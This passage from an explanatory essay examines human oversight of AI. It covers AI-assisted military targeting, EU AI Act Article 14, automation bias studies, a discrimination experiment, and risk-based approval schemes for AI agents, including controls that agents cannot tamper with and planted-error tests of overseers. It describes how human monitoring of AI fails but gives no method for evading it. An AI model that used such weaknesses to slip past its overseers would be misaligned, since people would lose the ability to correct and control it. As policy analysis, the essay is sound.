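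Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir disputes this and says there is no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so nobody outside the Pentagon can yet say how much each cause contributed.

If the intelligence was out of date, a person who approved the strike from the same file would have seen nothing wrong with it. Utah's doctors have a similar problem when they judge a prescription using only the answers to a chatbot's questions. Human approval adds protection if the person has different information, such as a recent photograph, or enough time to look for some. A rate of 1,000 targets a day means one every 86 seconds. Ten officers sharing the work around the clock could spend about 14 minutes on each target. The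 number of people who did this work and the time they took are not public.

Common sense would help here. People know that buildings change hands, and that a place that was a barracks some years ago may be something else now. A simple rule could supply part of that knowledge, just as a checklist improved Claudius's prices. For example, the software could exclude from its proposed targets any building that nobody had looked at in the past week. This would slow the campaign, and commanders would have to accept the delay.

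Maven's role also shows why a rule about autonomous weapons may miss much of the danger. Under the directive's definition, a missile that flies to a target chosen by an officer isn't autonomous, even if software proposed the target and the officer merely agreed. CSIS argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, which would at least subject it to the same testing requirements.

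### Talks at the UN and between the United States and China

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a UN convention that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a binding treaty by 2026 that would ban weapons which work without human control and can't comply with the laws of war. The Geneva talks had the more modest mandate of drafting the elements of a possible agreement for a conference in 2026, without deciding whether it would be binding. The talks work by consensus, so any government can block a text, including those with the most advanced weapons, which have the most to lose from an agreement.

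In 2024 US President Biden and Chinese President Xi agreed on a narrower point, that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Petrov's example is most relevant to this decision, because acting on a false alarm could kill millions of people, while a few minutes of doubt would do comparatively little harm.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. China's account, quoted by the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which is broader and doesn't mention weapons.

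Even a written promise that humans will be "involved" would require very little. Humans were involved when the Patriot crew fired at the Tornado, and reportedly when an officer approved the strike on Minab. A more useful agreement would specify what the person must have, such as a second source of information and a minimum time to consider it. Compliance would be hard to verify, because an inspector can't tell from the outside of a drone whether a human approved its target. In September, the two governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. As an easier first step, they could use it to warn each other quickly when an automated system has fired by mistake.

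## European law on human oversight and the experiments that test its assumption

The European Union's AI Act specifies in some detail what human overseers must be able to do with AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those employers use to choose staff. Article 14 is based on the assumption that a person with the right information, training and authority will catch the system's errors. This is close to the fifth premise of the argument for withholding autonomy, that a human overseer would notice an error and act in time. The evidence for the assumption is mixed.

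### What Article 14 requires

Suppose an employer uses a system that gives each job applicant a score out of 100. Under *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, the system's provider must design it so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It must be proportionate to those risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider must build the necessary measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer, here the employer, to put in place.

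The fourth paragraph lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Clause | The overseer must be able to | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly | Notice that it has begun to reject nearly everyone with a foreign degree |
| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that a score of 92 can make a weak application look strong |
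| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know whether 92 is a ranking or a prediction of performance |
| (d) | Ignore, override or reverse the output, or not use the system | Interview someone whom it scored at 30 |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Halt the scoring without losing any applications |

The "safe state" in the last clause matters because stopping can itself do harm, as it did when driverless taxis blocked fire crews in San Francisco. Clause (b) requires only that the overseer be able to stay aware of the bias, not to overcome it.

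The fifth paragraph adds a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person would catch 60% of false matches, and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would catch 84%. Two people looking at the same blurred picture will often make the same mistake, so the real gain is probably smaller. There is also a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the rule doesn't apply if European or national law considers it disproportionate. An innocent person can lose their freedom because of a false match in these areas.

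Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. But *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that Article 14 requires only that a human be able to override the system, not that one be present, so a human on the loop can be enough.

These duties don't bind anyone yet. They were due to apply to systems like the hiring example from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The trade association Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* says the delay is meant to allow time to prepare technical standards and other support.

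Article 22 of an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. An employer might try to get round this by having someone click "approve" on every rejection. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that well-designed oversight on the loop may protect people better than this kind of formal approval.

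### Why people monitor machines badly

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described what happens to operators when engineers automate an industrial plant. The engineers see the operators as unreliable and replace them where they can, but leave them the tasks nobody knows how to automate. The operators now have two jobs that are harder than they sound, watching the automatic system and taking over if it fails.

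Watching is hard because even a motivated person can't pay close attention for much more than half an hour to a screen where little happens. Taking over is hard because skills fade without use. Bainbridge describes how experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct themselves repeatedly. After a year of mostly watching, an experienced operator becomes more like an inexperienced one. Yet operators have to take over when something abnormal is happening, which is when the work needs the most skill. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) points out that switching from monitoring to controlling also takes time.

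Bainbridge also pointed out that if a company installs a computer because human judgement isn't good enough for a task, it can't expect the same judgement to tell when the computer is wrong. At most, the operator can see whether the results look acceptable. MYCIN's plainly incomplete advice on cholera would have failed that check, but a subtly wrong score for a job applicant would probably pass.

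Bainbridge's remedies included letting operators run the process by hand for a short part of each shift and having them practise on a simulator. Article 14 requires neither. A deployer could train its overseers well in their first week and find two years later that they had lost the skill.

Automation bias makes these problems worse. People may miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, or follow its advice when other evidence contradicts it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises several studies of the bias. In a 1999 study of flight tasks by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people checked their instruments less when they had an automated aid, and followed recommendations they would not have made themselves. In a later study, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen gave people files on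 criminal defendants awaiting trial, some with a computer's risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities.

People can also trust a machine too little. Article 14(4) mentions only the danger of relying on it too much, and a warning against that could lead someone who already ignores good advice to ignore more of it.

### What 106 experiments found

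*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each one measured how well people, an AI, and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the combinations, the AI advised and a person made the final decision, much as in the hiring example.

The experiments used different scales, so the researchers converted every result to a common measure, Hedges' g:

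g ≈ (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is the typical spread of the scores. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the combination scored about 2.3 points lower.

| Experiments | Combination compared with | g |
|---|---|---|
| All | The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| Tasks of choosing between options | The better of the two alone | −0.27 |
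| Tasks of creating something, such as a text or image | The better of the two alone | +0.19 |
| People alone did better than the AI | People alone | +0.46 |
| The AI alone did better than people | The AI alone | −0.54 |
| All | People alone | +0.64 |

On average, people did better with the AI than without it, but a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together seemed to help with creative tasks, but few experiments tested these, and the gain could be due to chance. Most high-risk uses of AI involve making choices, such as whom to hire or lend to.

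The most important factor was whether people or the AI did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one research team that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was also right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it override good advice and accept bad advice.

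An overseer who improves on this year's system may make next year's better system worse, while the law still requires the same powers to override it. But average results aren't enough to decide whether to keep a human, because a person may be worse than the machine overall and still better in unfamiliar cases, and most of the experiments counted all errors equally. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a human may be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors.

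Only three of the experiments assigned each partner a particular part of the work in advance. The result was positive (g = 0.22) but too uncertain to show much. More such experiments would have been useful, because most of the cases so far favour this arrangement.

The help that clause (c) suggests made no significant difference on average either, whether people were shown explanations of the AI's answers or how confident it was. But Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same studies and found a likely reason. The typical study gave people about 30 cases in one session, with no practice, and never told them which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with that feedback.

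When people got explanations without feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When people got both, the combination tended to do better (g = 0.30), although the estimate was uncertain enough to be consistent with no benefit. This comparison is between different studies, none of which varied feedback experimentally, so something else could explain the difference. It is still plausible that feedback helps, because people can't learn when to trust an adviser if they never find out when it was wrong.

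Many real overseers don't find out whether their decisions were right. An employer learns how the people it hired turned out but not how the rejected applicants would have done. An overseer who wrongly confirms rejections may continue for years without seeing any sign of a mistake.

### Professionals advised by a discriminatory AI

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's research centre that came closer to the conditions of the Act. The researchers recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to return, and the professionals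 earned more if they chose people who had done well.

One group of participants decided without AI advice. A second received advice from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. A third received advice from a "generic" AI, which used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade. Participants could choose whomever they liked, so the third group had a warning, an explanation and the power to override the AI, which is much of what Article 14(4) requires.

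The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. Those who decided without AI slightly favoured women. Those who used the fair AI showed no such preference, and those who used the discriminatory AI discriminated against women and Italians.

Gaudeul and colleagues don't attribute this to automation bias. Participants often departed from both AIs' advice, choosing an applicant the AI had graded clearly higher only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. They departed from it partly to suit their own preferences, so the human check added their biases to the AI's.

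The experiment paid participants for choosing strong applicants but not for being fair, which limits what it can show, although many employers create the same conflict. In later interviews, 13 of the professionals tended to put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The Commission's summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), concludes that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination".

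An American experiment had a similar result. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that University of Washington researchers asked people to pick three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and names and memberships signalled their race. When a simulated AI favoured one race, people tended to favour it too.

### False security and misplaced blame

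Results like these support a criticism that the policy researcher Ben Green (2021) made before the AI Act was law. Green surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. People mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require, and the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable because a human will supposedly catch the mistakes. An agency that would otherwise reject a system with a 10% error rate might buy it if the contract included human review. If the reviewers then catch few errors, the review provision has made things worse, because the agency wouldn't have bought the system without it.

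The policies also give agencies and suppliers someone else to blame. One of Green's cases is facial recognition in Detroit, where the police had rules for human review but still arrested an innocent man, Robert Williams, after a false match in 2020. The supplier can say that its software only suggests a match, and the agency can say that the officer should have checked. Reviewers often have little chance to check well. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying that they work to a tight schedule and "have many cases to review".

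In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure that they had little power to prevent. This person protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

Elish's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The automatic system started emergency pumps, but the operators shut them off because they thought there was too much water. Over a third of the reactor's core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which was full. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe where the accident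 began.

The operators did override a machine that was right. They had worse information than the machine, as did the air traffic controller who contradicted a collision-avoidance system at Überlingen. Clause (d) guarantees a power to override, but how useful that power is depends on the information the person has. Elish sees the same pattern in the fatal Uber crash of 2018, where the safety driver faced a possible manslaughter charge while the engineers' decisions got less attention. A remote worker who wrongly tells a Waymo car that a school bus isn't loading could easily become another example.

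Elish doesn't deny that operators can be at fault (the Uber driver was looking at a phone), but objects that people tend to blame only the nearest person. Article 14 could encourage this by making one employee formally responsible for stopping a system that they don't understand and have 20 seconds to check.

### What defenders of oversight reply

Article 14 applies alongside other requirements, including ones on accuracy and risk management, and its second paragraph refers to risks that persist despite them. On paper, then, oversight is the last safeguard, and a provider can't lawfully sell a carelessly built system on the grounds that someone will watch it. This gives the article's defenders a good reply to the charge that oversight excuses bad systems, though it remains to be seen whether regulators will enforce the other requirements firmly enough.

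*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) argues that besides catching errors, oversight can promote dignity, legitimacy and accountability, though it concedes that people often perform it poorly. Someone who has lost a job opportunity may reasonably want another person to have considered the application, even if this makes the decision no more accurate. But a clerk who approves 400 rejections in an afternoon hasn't considered any of the applications, so the argument supports real attention to fewer cases much better than it supports a token glance at all of them. The paper also notes that people trust an AI system more if they hear that a human is involved. That trust is a benefit only if the human is doing something useful, and otherwise it is the false security Green describes.

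The ability to challenge a decision is a stronger reason. Where the GDPR allows fully automated decisions, it generally gives people the right to have a human intervene and to contest the result. A person who reviews an appeal has an advantage over one who watches a stream of scores, because the applicant has a strong motive to find the mistake and may have information the system never had, such as a reference that explains a two-year gap in employment. Appeals can't replace other checks, because many people won't know that a machine rejected them or won't have time to object. But they bring in human judgement when someone already has a reason to doubt the system, as Petrov did when his screen showed only five missiles.

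Oversight can also be better designed. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into questions for employers, such as whether more than one person oversees each case and whether overseers' corrections lead to changes in the system. Employers could also have overseers record their own opinion before they see the score, which would at least show how often the score changes their minds.

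A regulator could require evidence that human oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts simple checklists with experiments that measure the oversight's effectiveness. With a checklist, an inspector confirms that there is a stop button and a training course. In an experiment, the employer might add 50 deliberately wrong scores to a month's work and count how many the overseers catch. Anthropic's test of permission prompts used this method, and most of the testers failed. Experiments cost more, and people may be more careful if they expect planted errors, though that would be welcome.

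Green proposes something similar. A government agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan. This would be slow, and Green proposes it only for governments. Regulators could demand the same evidence from companies, and the word "effectively" in Article 14 gives them some basis for doing so.

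### Oversight matched to risk

Agents make Article 14 harder to apply because they may take hundreds of actions in an hour. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that the Act requires someone to decide what kind of oversight each action needs, and that no existing software for controlling agents as they run does this satisfactorily. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that people do more of the oversight in advance by planning when an agent must stop or ask, and describes this as compatible with Article 14.

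In May 2026 researchers, AI companies and government institutes met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety. The Singapore consensus, published in July, came with guidance on managing agents, which takes much the same approach. The guidance assumes that nobody can approve every action of a busy agent. It says people should make decisions at points chosen according to how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is. Between those points, they can watch the agent, review its actions in batches or use another AI system to help. Greater autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default", so the deployer can relax the approvals as an agent proves reliable.

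Singapore's framework for agents lists four occasions for human approval: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits set by the user. A company could apply these to an agent that pays its invoices. The agent might pay bills under $500 to familiar suppliers by itself and request approval for larger ones. If a supplier's bank details had changed the day before, it would need approval for any amount, since the payment would be unusual and hard to reverse. Ordinary software can compare two account numbers, so this check doesn't depend on the agent's common sense.

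The guidance also says that when approval fails, people should be able to pause, redirect or stop an agent using controls it can't tamper with, and to undo its actions where possible. This goes further than Article 14's stop button, which doesn't reverse payments an agent has already made.

This approach fits the evidence better than a rule that a human must approve everything. Someone who sees three prompts a day has more time for each than someone who sees 300, and the prompts concern the errors that would do the most harm. But a deployer needs a lot of evidence to relax the approvals safely, because even 1,000 invoices paid without a mistake may not have included a fraudulent one. The record also covers only one version of the software, so the deployer should restore some approvals after a major update, as Waymo's trouble with school buses suggests.

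Bainbridge's problem remains too, because a clerk who sees only the strangest invoices may forget what an ordinary one looks like. The company could also send the clerk a random sample of routine payments and occasionally plant frauds to measure how many the clerk catches.
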